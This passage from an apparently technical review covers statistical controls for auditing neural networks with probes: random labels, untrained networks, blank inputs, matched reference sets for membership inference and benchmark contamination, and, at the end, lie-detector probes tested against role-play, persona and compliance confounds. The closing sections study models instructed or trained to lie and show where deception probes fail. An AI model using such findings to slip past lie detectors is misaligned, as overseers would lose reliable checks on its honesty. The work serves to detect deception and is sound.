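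Mehrafarin and Konstas report both controls and use them to answer different questions. They call the fixed labels uninformative only when a probe trained on one task is tested on another, because the two tasks' random labels are unrelated. For an auditor who wants to know whether position explains the score, the shuffle within position is the better control because it breaks the link between activation and label while keeping the link between position and label.

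The same method works for the invented transcripts, where shuffling labels freely could not show that a probe relied on length. If the auditor shuffles labels only among transcripts of nearly equal length, the ones labelled deceptive will still be longer on average, so a probe that relies on length will score close to its original 0.775 on the shuffled labels too.

Shuffling labels within each position controls only for position, because it also erases differences between questions. Some questions may be so easy that activations from almost any point in the reasoning recover the answer. A probe that recognised these questions would beat this control without detecting anything about the individual activation. Shuffling labels within each question would test whether this is happening.

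### What an untrained network supplies

Random labels leave the network unchanged, so they cannot be used to test whether training put the information in the network's representations. To test that, the auditor keeps the real labels and runs the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights.

An untrained copy of a network can do surprisingly well. It still gives each word a fixed vector and mixes each word with its neighbours. Averaging its activations over a film review gives something like a scrambled word count, from which a linear probe can learn that "awful" tends to occur in bad reviews. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, some components of a randomly initialised BERT's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The paper calls this an easy case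 because correcting for the number of correlations tested removes the spurious ones. Results far above chance but no better than an untrained network's are more troublesome.

The appendix turns the comparison into a formal test. The analyst computes a chosen statistic, such as the probe's held-out accuracy, for the trained network. The analyst then randomises the network many times, repeats the whole analysis on each copy, and counts how many copies match or beat the trained network. This count gives a p-value whose resolution depends on the number of copies. The paper uses 100 copies in each of three experiments.

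- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies, although the later layers trended upwards.
- **Parts of speech.** Measured against guessing the commonest tag, the effects were large. Measured against the randomised copies they shrank substantially, and only the middle layers remained significant.
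- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The copies kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

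The paper describes the improvement over the random layers as slight, despite the size of that last figure. The standard deviation here measures how much the randomised copies differ among themselves. Copies that share the same embeddings may differ very little, which can make a slight improvement look large when it is measured in standard deviations. An auditor should therefore report the gain in accuracy or explained variance next to the standardised effect. For sentiment, the failure to beat the copies with 1,000 sentences does not establish that training added nothing.

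Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from a few components, called latents, chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept. To check this at scale, they have a language model describe what a latent responds to, then test whether the description helps pick out the tokens that activate it.

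Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In the largest model, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. The gap was clearer in smaller models, which fits earlier work on one-layer transformers. They do not settle why random networks score so well. Language may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or the layers may add sparse structure of their own.

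A different measure, the spread of each latent's activity across tokens, did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained models, this spread increased from earlier to later layers, as one would expect of abstract features. In the random models, latents mostly activated on one or a few tokens. Training had therefore changed what the latents represent, but the average description score did not reflect the change.

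Heap and colleagues also included a control that replaced every input token with fresh random noise, and its scores were near chance. The trained network scored well above this control, but so did the random networks. Beating the control therefore shows little more than that each word enters the network as a consistent vector.

### Choosing what to randomise

Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained network, and their linear probe tagged parts of speech from it with 96.3% accuracy. Logistic regression on Li and colleagues' random GPT-2 reached 38.84%. The experiments differ in several ways, but one difference that probably matters a good deal is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them, while Li and colleagues reset the whole network. "An untrained network" can therefore mean different controls, each of which tests a different explanation.

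| Control | What it keeps | What a clear advantage over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The text and the architecture | That these supply the result without training |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The word vectors as well | That the word vectors alone supply it |
| One layer re-randomised | All the other layers | That the other layers supply it without this one |
| An earlier checkpoint | Training up to that point | That the result predates the later training |
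| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | That an arbitrary direction would do as well as the one tested |
| Blank content, same positions | The positions read and their number | That the choice of positions supplies it |

An auditor who re-randomises one layer should take the activations directly after it. A drop measured further on may occur only because the later layers received input unlike any in training. The scale of the random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues drew some random weights to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, and the resulting networks resembled the trained ones more closely than networks with the actual starting weights did. They suspect that the size of the weights is responsible.

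A claim about the effect of one particular stage of training needs a control network saved just before that stage. A fully random network is too weak a control, because a network with only ordinary pretraining would beat it. Zolfaghari's honesty probes already scored well above chance before fine-tuning, and anyone using random weights as the control would have attributed all of that to the fine-tuning.

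Random rotation appears on the *Dead Salmons* list of cheap controls, but it cannot test whether a property is decodable. Rotating the activations by a matrix $Q$ leaves all distances and angles unchanged. If the probe's weights rotate in the same way, the score is identical:

$$(Qw) \cdot (Qh) = w \cdot h$$

A linear probe refitted to the rotated activations therefore does exactly as well as before, provided its penalty depends only on the overall size of the weights. Every rotated copy ties with the original, and the p-value is 1 whatever the network encodes. Rotation becomes useful when the auditor keeps the direction fixed, for instance one averaged from a handful of prompt pairs:

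$$w \cdot (Qh) = (Q^\top w) \cdot h$$

This amounts to replacing $w$ with a random direction of the same length, a comparison that researchers also use when they intervene on activations.

### Reading the same places in a blank input

Even with a trained network and correct labels, a probe can score highly for reasons unrelated to the input's content if the analyst's choice of activations reveals the answer. *Sparse Groundings*, a benchmark for claims about what vision models represent, includes an example. A vision model divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each. To test whether the model represents an object's position, an analyst would normally average the activations of the patches that cover the object and train a probe to predict its location from that average.

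In one benchmark, a probe on SigLIP 2 activations predicted which cell of a 7 × 7 grid contained an object, using patches selected by the object's location. Its balanced accuracy was 0.991, where chance is about 0.02. On patches from the same locations in a uniform blank image, the probe scored 0.998. It didn't need the object because the activations encode each patch's position, and the analyst had already used the object's location to choose the patches. Blank images gave at least 0.978 in all eight representations tested.

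The benchmark's other control takes the same number of patches from the background of the real image. These patches keep the scene but leave out the object, while the blank image keeps only the coordinates. In every model tested, probes could recover an object's identity and attributes such as colour from patches outside it as well as from patches on it. The network seems to spread information about an object across the whole image, so decoding it from the object's own patches does not show that the network stores it there. On natural photographs, however, probes on the object's patches outperformed the strongest control in five of six models.

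The auditor in the invented example could apply the same idea to text by replacing every token of each transcript with the same neutral token, keeping the original lengths, and running the probe's whole training procedure on the resulting activations. If the new probe separated the honest transcripts from the deceptive ones about as well as the original probe did, the original probe's score could not count as evidence of deception.

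## Building a reference set and testing whether it is adequate

Random labels, untrained networks and blank inputs don't change the two sets of texts that an auditor compares, but in some audits the second set is itself the control. To test for benchmark contamination, for example, the auditor compares the suspect benchmark questions with a reference set of questions that the model did not see in training. If a probe separates the two sets, the model may remember the suspect questions, but the probe may only have detected that the reference questions have a different author or a later date.

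Membership inference is the general problem of working out whether given data were in a model's training set (members) or not (non-members). Researchers use it to look for copyrighted books, private records and leaked test questions. Most methods use the model's output probabilities instead of its activations, but the lessons about reference sets apply equally to probes.

### What makes two sets exchangeable

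Two sets are exchangeable if, without the property under test, swapping their labels would leave every distribution unchanged. Braun turns this into a practical requirement that, assuming no contamination, someone who knows only an item's text should do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from.

A network computes its activations from the text. If two sets of texts follow the same distribution and the network trained on neither, so do their activations, at every layer and for any probe. When the texts follow the same distribution, any difference beyond chance must therefore come from training. A permutation test depends on the same condition, because shuffling the labels imitates the null hypothesis only if each item could equally well have had the other label.

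### Ways to build a reference set

Only random assignment before training guarantees exchangeability. If someone adds a random half of a pool of items to the training data and withholds the rest, the halves differ only by chance, even in properties nobody thought to measure, and the permutation test accounts for those chance differences. Auditors rarely control the training of a large model, but Oren and colleagues released a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had deliberately contaminated with a random part of the test file of PIQA, a benchmark of physical common sense. Braun recovered the withheld questions by removing the injected ones from the public file, but the resulting audit was inconclusive.

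*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) reviews cheaper ways to randomise. Researchers can fine-tune an existing model on a random half of some data, although the results may not carry over to pretraining. They can also insert artificial sequences into a training corpus and hold back others from the same generator, as Meeus and other researchers did with the 1.3-billion-parameter model CroissantLLM. For sequences repeated 1,000 times, a method that compares the model's loss with another model's reached an AUROC of 0.704. The activation probe by Liu and colleagues, the contamination detector that Braun set out to correct, scored 0.480, so it missed a signal that the loss comparison detected. The sequences were more unusual than ordinary text and therefore easier to memorise, so 0.704 is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

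For a benchmark that is already public, the next best option is to commission new questions written to match the old ones. GSM1k's creators matched it to GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, on the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and how often people solve the questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports a test in which 19 annotators saw five questions at a time, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval is about 19.5% to 24.2%, so the result is compatible with guessing and also with a small difference that annotators can detect.

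Some models score up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Braun notes that memorisation could explain the gap, but so could an imperfect match between the two benchmarks, or models adapting to the style of GSM8K. Commissioning a matched benchmark is also expensive. Braun recommends that benchmark authors instead set aside a random share of their questions at the start and release it separately, which would give later auditors a randomised reference set.

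A third option is to compare the training part of a corpus with a part that its developers held out. The Pile, a large public text collection, comes with such a split, and several model families, including Pythia, were trained on it. Meeus and colleagues treat the split as properly randomised, which would make it as good as random assignment. Braun ranks it lower because some parts of the Pile drift over time, and recommends checking each part separately. Processing after the split also matters. In the DataComp project, for instance, developers take a random sample of web data and then filter out low-quality items before training. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, note that the non-members must go through exactly the same filter.

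Most published datasets for membership inference separate members from non-members by date or source. WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. This split is convenient because it works for any model trained between those dates and doesn't require access to the training data. But the two sets differ in topic and vocabulary, so they are not exchangeable. Sets taken from different websites have the same problem.

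### The blind-classifier check

Before running the audited model, an auditor can test a reference set by training a blind classifier to distinguish it from the set being tested for memorisation, using the text alone. If the classifier scores well above chance, the sets are not exchangeable, and a probe's ability to separate them is not evidence of memorisation.

The simplest features are word counts. Meeus and colleagues count every word that occurs in at least 5% of the training documents and pass the counts to a random forest, which takes a vote among 500 shallow decision trees. Das and colleagues also use two more targeted methods. One extracts all the dates in a text and predicts membership if none is later than a threshold. The other searches for short runs of words that are common among members and rare among non-members, and predicts membership if a text contains any of them.

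Braun combines four groups of features:

- sequences of three to five characters
- surface measures, such as length, the share of digits and punctuation, and average word length
- the average of the text's token embeddings
- the probabilities that an independent language model assigns to the text

This classifier is not completely blind because its embeddings come from the audited model, but it uses nothing that the model's layers compute. The independent model must not have trained on the suspect items either. If it has, the blind score will be too high and the auditor may reject a good reference set.

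The blind classifier should be scored on held-out data, using the same folds as the probe. The choice of folds can matter a lot. On BookMIA, a dataset of book excerpts, Das and colleagues' word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.914, against 0.880 for the best published method that used the model. When they kept each author's books on one side of the split, the blind score fell to 0.803. The dataset fails the check either way, but the blind classifier beats the published method only if it can recognise authors from its training data.

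When the score is high, the auditor can also look for the problem in the words that were most useful to the classifier. In Meeus and colleagues' WikiMIA classifier, these were years, such as 2014 and 2023. In BookMIA they included "didn" and "wasn", because one set contained more contractions. In a set of arXiv abstracts they included "training" and "github", which reflect a change in research topics.

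### Eight published datasets

Das and colleagues ran blind classifiers on eight datasets and compared the results with the best published results from methods that use a model. All figures below are percentages. "Members caught" is the share of members that a method identifies while wrongly flagging the stated share of non-members.

| Dataset | Members and non-members | Measure | Best with model | Blind |
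|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Events before 2017; after the start of 2023 | Members caught at 5% | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| BookMIA | Books memorised by GPT-3; books from 2023 on | AUROC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wiki | Articles before March 2020; after August 2023 | AUROC | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers before July 2020; August 2020 | AUROC | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers before March 2023; March 2023 | Members caught at 1% | 5.9 | 10.6 |
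| arXiv, one month each | February 2023; March 2023 | Members caught at 1% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| LAION-MI | English image captions; captions translated into English | Members caught at 1% | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Gutenberg | Old books added to the site before February 2019; after | Members caught at 1% | 18.8 | 55.1 |

On WikiMIA, the date rule alone identified 52.3% of members, more than the best method with access to a model. Das and colleagues conclude that evaluations on these datasets provide no evidence about whether a model leaks its training data.

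The blind classifier's lead is below one point on three of the datasets, which could easily be noise. But even if it only comes close to the other method, the same differences in the text could explain that method's score. The other method may still detect some memorisation even where the blind classifier wins. Two of the datasets, Temporal Wiki and Temporal arXiv, contain these text differences by design, because Duan and colleagues built them to demonstrate that a gap in time inflates the scores.

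Unlike the many methods that only apply a formula to a model's output probabilities, a probe trains on labelled members and non-members, so it can learn the vocabulary of each set directly. The blind score is therefore an especially relevant comparison for probes. Liu and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA and 0.603 on ArxivMIA, both of which split texts by date. Meeus and colleagues reached about 0.99 and 0.596 on the same datasets using word counts. On Oren and colleagues' contaminated models, where the split was random, the probe scored 0.540 for questions injected once and 0.519 for questions injected twice. The probe therefore scored higher on the datasets that a blind classifier can also separate.

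### Trying to repair a mismatch

Several of the eight datasets already include an attempt at matching. In the Gutenberg set, both groups contain only books first published between 1850 and 1910, yet word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.997. The main reason was that the standard text Project Gutenberg adds to its books had changed over the years. After Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last tenth of every book, the AUROC was still 0.889. The books added later contained fewer old spellings such as "mediæval" and fewer racial slurs.

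Choosing texts from just before and just after the end of the training data works better. On arXiv papers from February and March 2023, Meeus and colleagues' classifier scored 0.534 ± 0.027. But vocabulary can change within a month. Das and colleagues found the terms "GPT-4" and "iccvfinalcopy" about 25 times as often in the March papers as in the February ones. GPT-4 came out in March, and papers were due that month for ICCV, a computer vision conference.

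Sets can match on average even when a few items reveal which set they came from. The captions in LAION-MI were selected to be hard for a classifier to tell apart, but Das and colleagues noticed that a few of the English captions contained Cyrillic letters or non-breaking spaces, which almost never appeared in the machine-translated captions. Using short character sequences, they identified 8.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, which gives a balanced accuracy of (0.089 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.54, four points above chance. A few odd captions can therefore produce a larger effect than some contamination audits are meant to detect.

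Even a random split can lose its exchangeability if researchers clean it afterwards. Held-out texts often repeat passages from the training data. In the Pile's Wikipedia articles, on average 32.5% of the runs of seven words in held-out text also occur in the training set, and in GitHub code the share reaches 76.9%. This blurs the line between members and non-members, so Duan and colleagues removed the held-out texts with the most overlap. Meeus and colleagues measured the AUROC of their blind classifier before and after:

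| Part of the Pile | Random split | Mild filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 |
| Web pages | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| PubMed | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 |
| arXiv | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.730 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.799 |
| GitHub | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 |

The mild filter removed texts that shared more than 80% of their 13-word runs with the training data, and the strict filter removed texts that shared more than 20% of their 7-word runs. Both filters applied only to the non-members. Where most texts overlap heavily, as on GitHub, the few that pass the filters are unusual, so the classifier can recognise them.

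Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *OLMo-Detect*. They filtered the non-members strictly, then searched the public training data of the model OLMo 2 for members that resembled the remaining non-members. They matched the two sets on word frequencies, the number and total length of the texts, and, where applicable, dates and quality scores. A word-count classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.52 in all nine domains of the resulting benchmark. However, results on such a selection may not hold for more typical texts, and in two further domains the filter removed every non-member.

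Shi and colleagues also built a second version with members drawn at random from the training data, matched only in number and length. This changed existing methods' scores by up to 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUROC by 0.29 for a method based on the model's loss, but lowered it by 0.31 for a method that divides the loss by how well the text compresses. A poor reference set can hide a real signal as well as create a false one. A probe trained on the two sets will usually score higher when they are mismatched, because it can learn whichever difference is there, but the score of a probe with a fixed direction could rise or fall.

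### How close to chance is close enough

In Braun's tests, a blind classifier had a balanced accuracy of about 0.855 on WikiMIA, and Braun's procedure gives no verdict on such a dataset. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.490 and 0.521 on GitHub and Wikipedia texts from the Pile, with 500 items in each set, and between 0.508 and 0.515 on the PIQA questions. The figures are from a single-author preprint, but the Pile results agree with those of Meeus and colleagues for the same two sources.

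The highest Pile score, 0.521, came from 1,000 Wikipedia articles. Its standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.521 \times 0.479}{1000}} = 0.016$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.55. (The interval is only rough, because the cross-validated predictions share training data.) The score is compatible with a perfect match, but also with a mismatch of two or even five points. That is at least as large as the one- to two-point effects that Braun's test could reliably detect in simulations. Those effects are differences in accuracy between layers, not blind scores, but a probe that picks up the mismatch better at some layers than at others can turn one into the other.

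Finding no significant difference from 0.5 is too weak a requirement. With 1,000 items, a one-sided test at the 5% level would find no significant difference about 65% of the time for a blind classifier whose true accuracy is 0.52. Smaller sets make this result even more likely. The smallest domain in Shi and colleagues' benchmark has 113 items in each set, and a single AUROC near 0.5 from so few items has a 95% interval of about ±0.075. A classifier trained on so little text may also fail to learn a difference that exists.

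The auditor should decide beforehand how large a mismatch to tolerate, measured as the blind classifier's accuracy above 0.50, and require the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below that margin. The margin should be well below the smallest effect the auditor wants to report. The check needs about 2,400 items for an interval of ±2 points around 0.50, and about 9,600 for ±1 point. The audit can use fewer items than the check. Because the blind classifier needs only text, an auditor with a large corpus can draw extra items for the check from the same two sources. This is not possible with GSM1k, which has about a thousand questions.

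A reference set does not need to match as precisely when the effect is large. GSM8K, one of the nine domains in Shi and colleagues' benchmark, has 1,040 training problems and 1,040 held-out ones. Their blind classifier, which did not use the model, scored 0.52. The more effective methods that used the model had an average AUROC of 0.88, so a mismatch worth a few points could not account for the result.

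Random assignment removes the need for a margin. If PIQA questions were assigned to the training data at random, a blind score of 0.515 reflects chance in the assignment, which the permutation test already accounts for. The blind check is still worth running, because a score well above chance would reveal a mistake in handling the data. The auditor should also confirm that the files contain the expected questions. Braun checked that all 1,000 injected questions used in the audit appeared in the public test file, because otherwise the leftover questions might have come from a different population.

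### What a blind classifier can miss

A blind score is only a lower bound on the difference between two sets, as Meeus and colleagues stress, because a better classifier might find a larger difference. On WikiMIA, for example, Das and colleagues used word counts to identify 94.7% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, a balanced accuracy of about 0.95. Braun's classifier used many more features but reached only 0.855. The comparison is not exact, because the two checks may have used excerpts of different lengths, but a classifier that scores about nine points too low on an easy dataset could also score a few points too low on a hard one.

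Each type of feature misses some differences between sets. Word counts ignore word order, and a classifier that drops rare words will miss a term that occurs in 1% of the texts. Cleaning a text before counting can delete formatting that distinguishes one set from the other. A classifier that used only whole words might also have missed the stray characters in LAION-MI. An auditor should therefore try several types of feature, including some that were not used to build the sets. Shi and colleagues chose their members to match the word frequencies of the non-members, so a word-count classifier was bound to have difficulty telling them apart. A classifier based on word order or meaning would be a more demanding test.

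Difficulty matters especially in contamination audits because activations can indicate whether a model is likely to answer a question correctly. Two mathematics problems can use similar words and numbers even though one is much harder. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports a timed test in which 14 annotators solved as many GSM8K problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07, and then did the same with GSM1k. It concludes that GSM1k is about as difficult as GSM8K, or slightly easier. Problems that are equally hard for people may still differ in difficulty for a language model.

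No text classifier can establish that the reference items were absent from the training data. If some were present, the two sets differ less in their exposure and the audit loses power. To check, the auditor has to search the training corpus, as Shi and colleagues did, or know when and how the reference items were written.

### Repeating the audit on a substitute model

A probe uses features that a neural network has computed, and these may capture differences in the text that no list of hand-picked features includes. One way to check for this is to repeat the whole audit, with the same two sets and labels, on a model that did not train on the suspect items. If the probe separates the sets there too, the separation must come from the texts themselves.

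*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) uses this control for models that predict the labels of new rows from a table of labelled rows. The audit tests whether a whole table was in the training data. For each table, the auditor changes the input in 20 ways, for example by adding copies of the test rows with wrong labels, and condenses the model's responses into several hundred numbers. A classifier then learns which of these numbers indicate membership, using tables whose membership is known.

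On SAP-RPT-1-OSS, a model trained on about two million real tables, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.994. The researchers then ran the same procedure on TabPFN-2.5, which was trained only on synthetic tables. The labels still marked which tables were in SAP-RPT-1-OSS's training data, yet the AUROC was 0.689. The two groups of tables therefore differed noticeably even apart from their use in training, and comparing 0.994 with the chance level of 0.5 would have exaggerated the evidence that the classifier detected training membership.

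In a harder version of the audit, the auditor knows only that certain tables were not in the training data, and looks for tables that produce unusual responses. SAP-RPT-1-OSS scored 0.652 and the substitute scored 0.442. Wahdany and colleagues report the difference, 0.210, as the signal. It exceeds the audited model's 0.152 margin over chance because the substitute scored below chance.

For TabDPT, another model trained on real tables, the conclusion depended on the classifier. The audited model scored 0.011 below the substitute with logistic regression, but it scored 0.084 above the substitute with a stronger classifier. An auditor who had not chosen the classifier in advance could have reported either result.

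The substitute should resemble the audited model in everything except its exposure to the items. TabPFN-2.5 doesn't fully meet this condition as a substitute for SAP-RPT-1-OSS, which had trained on real tables in general and not only on the ones under test. SAP-RPT-1-OSS might respond differently to some kinds of real table even if it had never seen those particular ones. Although an untrained network has never seen the items, it would be a worse substitute because it cannot process their content as a trained model does.

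An auditor of a language model needs a substitute model of similar ability whose training data are public or predate the suspect items. Braun proposes Pythia for an audit of GSM8K, because its training set, the Pile, dates from before the benchmark circulated widely. Pythia would be a reasonable control for wording and style, but probably a poor one for difficulty if the audited model is much better at mathematics. The activations of a model that fails nearly every problem may carry little information about which problems a stronger model would solve.

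## Separating deception from the cues that accompany it

An audit for lying needs a set of lies and a reference set of honest answers, and researchers usually have to produce both. Language models seldom lie without a reason, so researchers tell them to lie, assign them a character or offer them an incentive. They collect the honest answers without these prompts. The two sets then differ in the prompt as well as in honesty, so a probe can separate them from the prompt alone.

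### What differs between the training pairs

A common design comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They place the same true scientific facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and train a probe to tell the two conditions apart. They leave out the last five tokens of each fact, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. The remaining text contains no lie, and the two conditions differ only in the instruction.

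Natarajan and colleagues note that this probe still scored above 0.96 AUROC on other datasets, which covered sandbagging and insider trading. They also note that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues retrained and compared eight probes from earlier work. All eight are linear, so they differ mainly in their training data.

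| Probe | What differs between its honest and deceptive examples |
|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | Whether a simple statement about a city or a Spanish word is true |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | The instruction (honest or dishonest) before a true fact |
| Zou RepE | The same, with "untruthful" in place of "dishonest" |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Whether a character with an incentive tells the truth or deceives |
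| Cooney Did-You-Lie | The instruction and the answer, read at the reply to "Did you lie?" |
| Cundy DolusChat | Only the answer, which repeats or contradicts the system prompt |
| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair | "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" |

### When two labels agree on every example

An instruction to lie and an actual lie are different things, and a probe can learn the difference only from cases where the model disobeys. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a single-author preprint, gives a formula for how often the two labels agree. It assumes that the researcher asks each question once under each instruction and that every answer is either true or false:

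$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

Here $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the model's rates of lying under the honest and the deceptive instruction. In Jayabahu's tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of the examples. A Gemma model followed both instructions perfectly, so the labels agreed on all of them. The model that follows instructions best therefore provides the least useful training data. To collect 25 disagreements, a researcher needs about 500 examples if the labels agree 95% of the time and about 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time, and cannot collect any if the labels always agree.

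Jayabahu also tested such probes with no lies to detect, by inserting responses that didn't give the requested value and so were neither true nor false. Probes still identified the instruction with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000, but those scores were inflated because test examples shared episodes with training examples. With whole episodes and instruction wordings held out, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.95, still well above chance.

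Jayabahu calls complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing" and shows how it can affect a truth probe. In a small game, the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. If the researcher trains a probe on conversations with allies, "the true bit" and "the answer the model is supposed to give" are the same label, although they are opposites in conversations with rivals.

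A Gemma-2-9B model, trained by reward to play the game, answered rivals falsely every time. The probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival conversations. The prescribed answer to a rival is the opposite of the true bit, so the same scores give an AUROC of 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations. An auditor who saw only the 0.006 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had learned to hide the truth.

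Ordinary held-out testing doesn't reveal the problem. In another experiment, two truth probes were both perfectly accurate on held-out ally conversations but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

The remedy worked in the game, but the probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples, so the extra data may have contributed. The bit was written in the prompt, so the probe may have found a retained copy of it rather than anything like a belief. The remedy also requires labelled deceptive conversations, which an auditor may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

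### True and false answers under the same prompt

Von Klinski and colleagues tested their eight probes on false answers that models give while playing a character. They wrote system prompts for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. They gave each character about 100 yes-or-no questions. For example, they asked the "staunch conspiracy theorist" whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set.

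Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered every question twice, once as the character and once as an ordinary assistant. A language model filtered the answers, and the first author then checked them by hand, which left 1,486 questions and 8,916 answers. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

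In this form the data have the same fault as the instruction pairs, because the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. The researchers therefore inserted both answers after the character's prompt. As the opposite check, they inserted both after the ordinary assistant's prompt. The two versions have the same answers and labels and differ only in the prompt.

They then built three further datasets, each of which sets truth against something that usually accompanies it.

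- **Likelihood.** True answers are usually also the ones a model is more likely to produce. Here the model sees a long quiz that awards points for wrong answers, after which it finds the wrong answer more likely in every pair.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the answer may agree or disagree with her. The true answer contradicts her belief.
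- **Compliance.** The system prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The correct answer breaks the rule, as in "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, as in "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every true answer as more honest than every false one, and 0 means the reverse. The table includes a version of the Marks/Bürger probe that the researchers adapted to chat conversations, and their own replacement.

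| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under assistant prompt | Both under character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | 0.628 | 0.766 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger, chat version | 0.899 | 0.976 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
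| Zou RepE | 0.921 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | 0.941 | 0.893 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.991 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.986 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair | 0.549 | 0.881 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | 0.196 | 0.090 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
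| Replacement | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The Did-You-Lie probe's score falls from 0.991 to 0.328 when only the system prompt changes. Under the assistant's prompt, the true answers are also more likely and fit the instructions, but neither holds under the character's prompt. Inserting answers the model wouldn't have given can't alone explain the drop, because both versions do that.

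On the compliance data, every earlier probe except Self-Description ranks most of the wrong but correctly formatted answers as more honest than the right ones. Results on the two Gemma models vary more. DolusChat scores 0.989 on compliance with Gemma 3 and 0.355 with Gemma 4. But the failures under the character's prompt recur on both models and are often worse. Zou RepE falls from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3, and Did-You-Lie falls from 1.000 to 0.171 on Gemma 4.

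### Fix the cue, then reverse it

A simple model of a probe shows why an auditor needs more than one of these tests. Suppose the score depends on whether an answer is true ($T$ = 1 or 0) and whether it complies with the prompt ($C$ = 1 or 0):

$$s = aT + bC$$

If true answers comply and false ones don't, the gap between them is $a + b$, where $a$ is the contribution from truthfulness and $b$ is the contribution from compliance. If compliance is the same for both, the gap is $a$. If false answers comply and true ones don't, the gap is $a - b$.

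A probe with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$ has gaps of 4, 1 and −2. It responds to truth, because it separates true from false answers when compliance is fixed, but it ranks them in the wrong order when compliance is reversed. A probe with $a = 0$ and $b = -1$ has gaps of −1, 0 and 1. It doesn't respond to truth, but it passes the reversed test because it reacts to broken instructions. The Self-Description probe, which scores 0.956 on the compliance data and 0.090 when both answers follow the assistant's prompt, may be of this kind.

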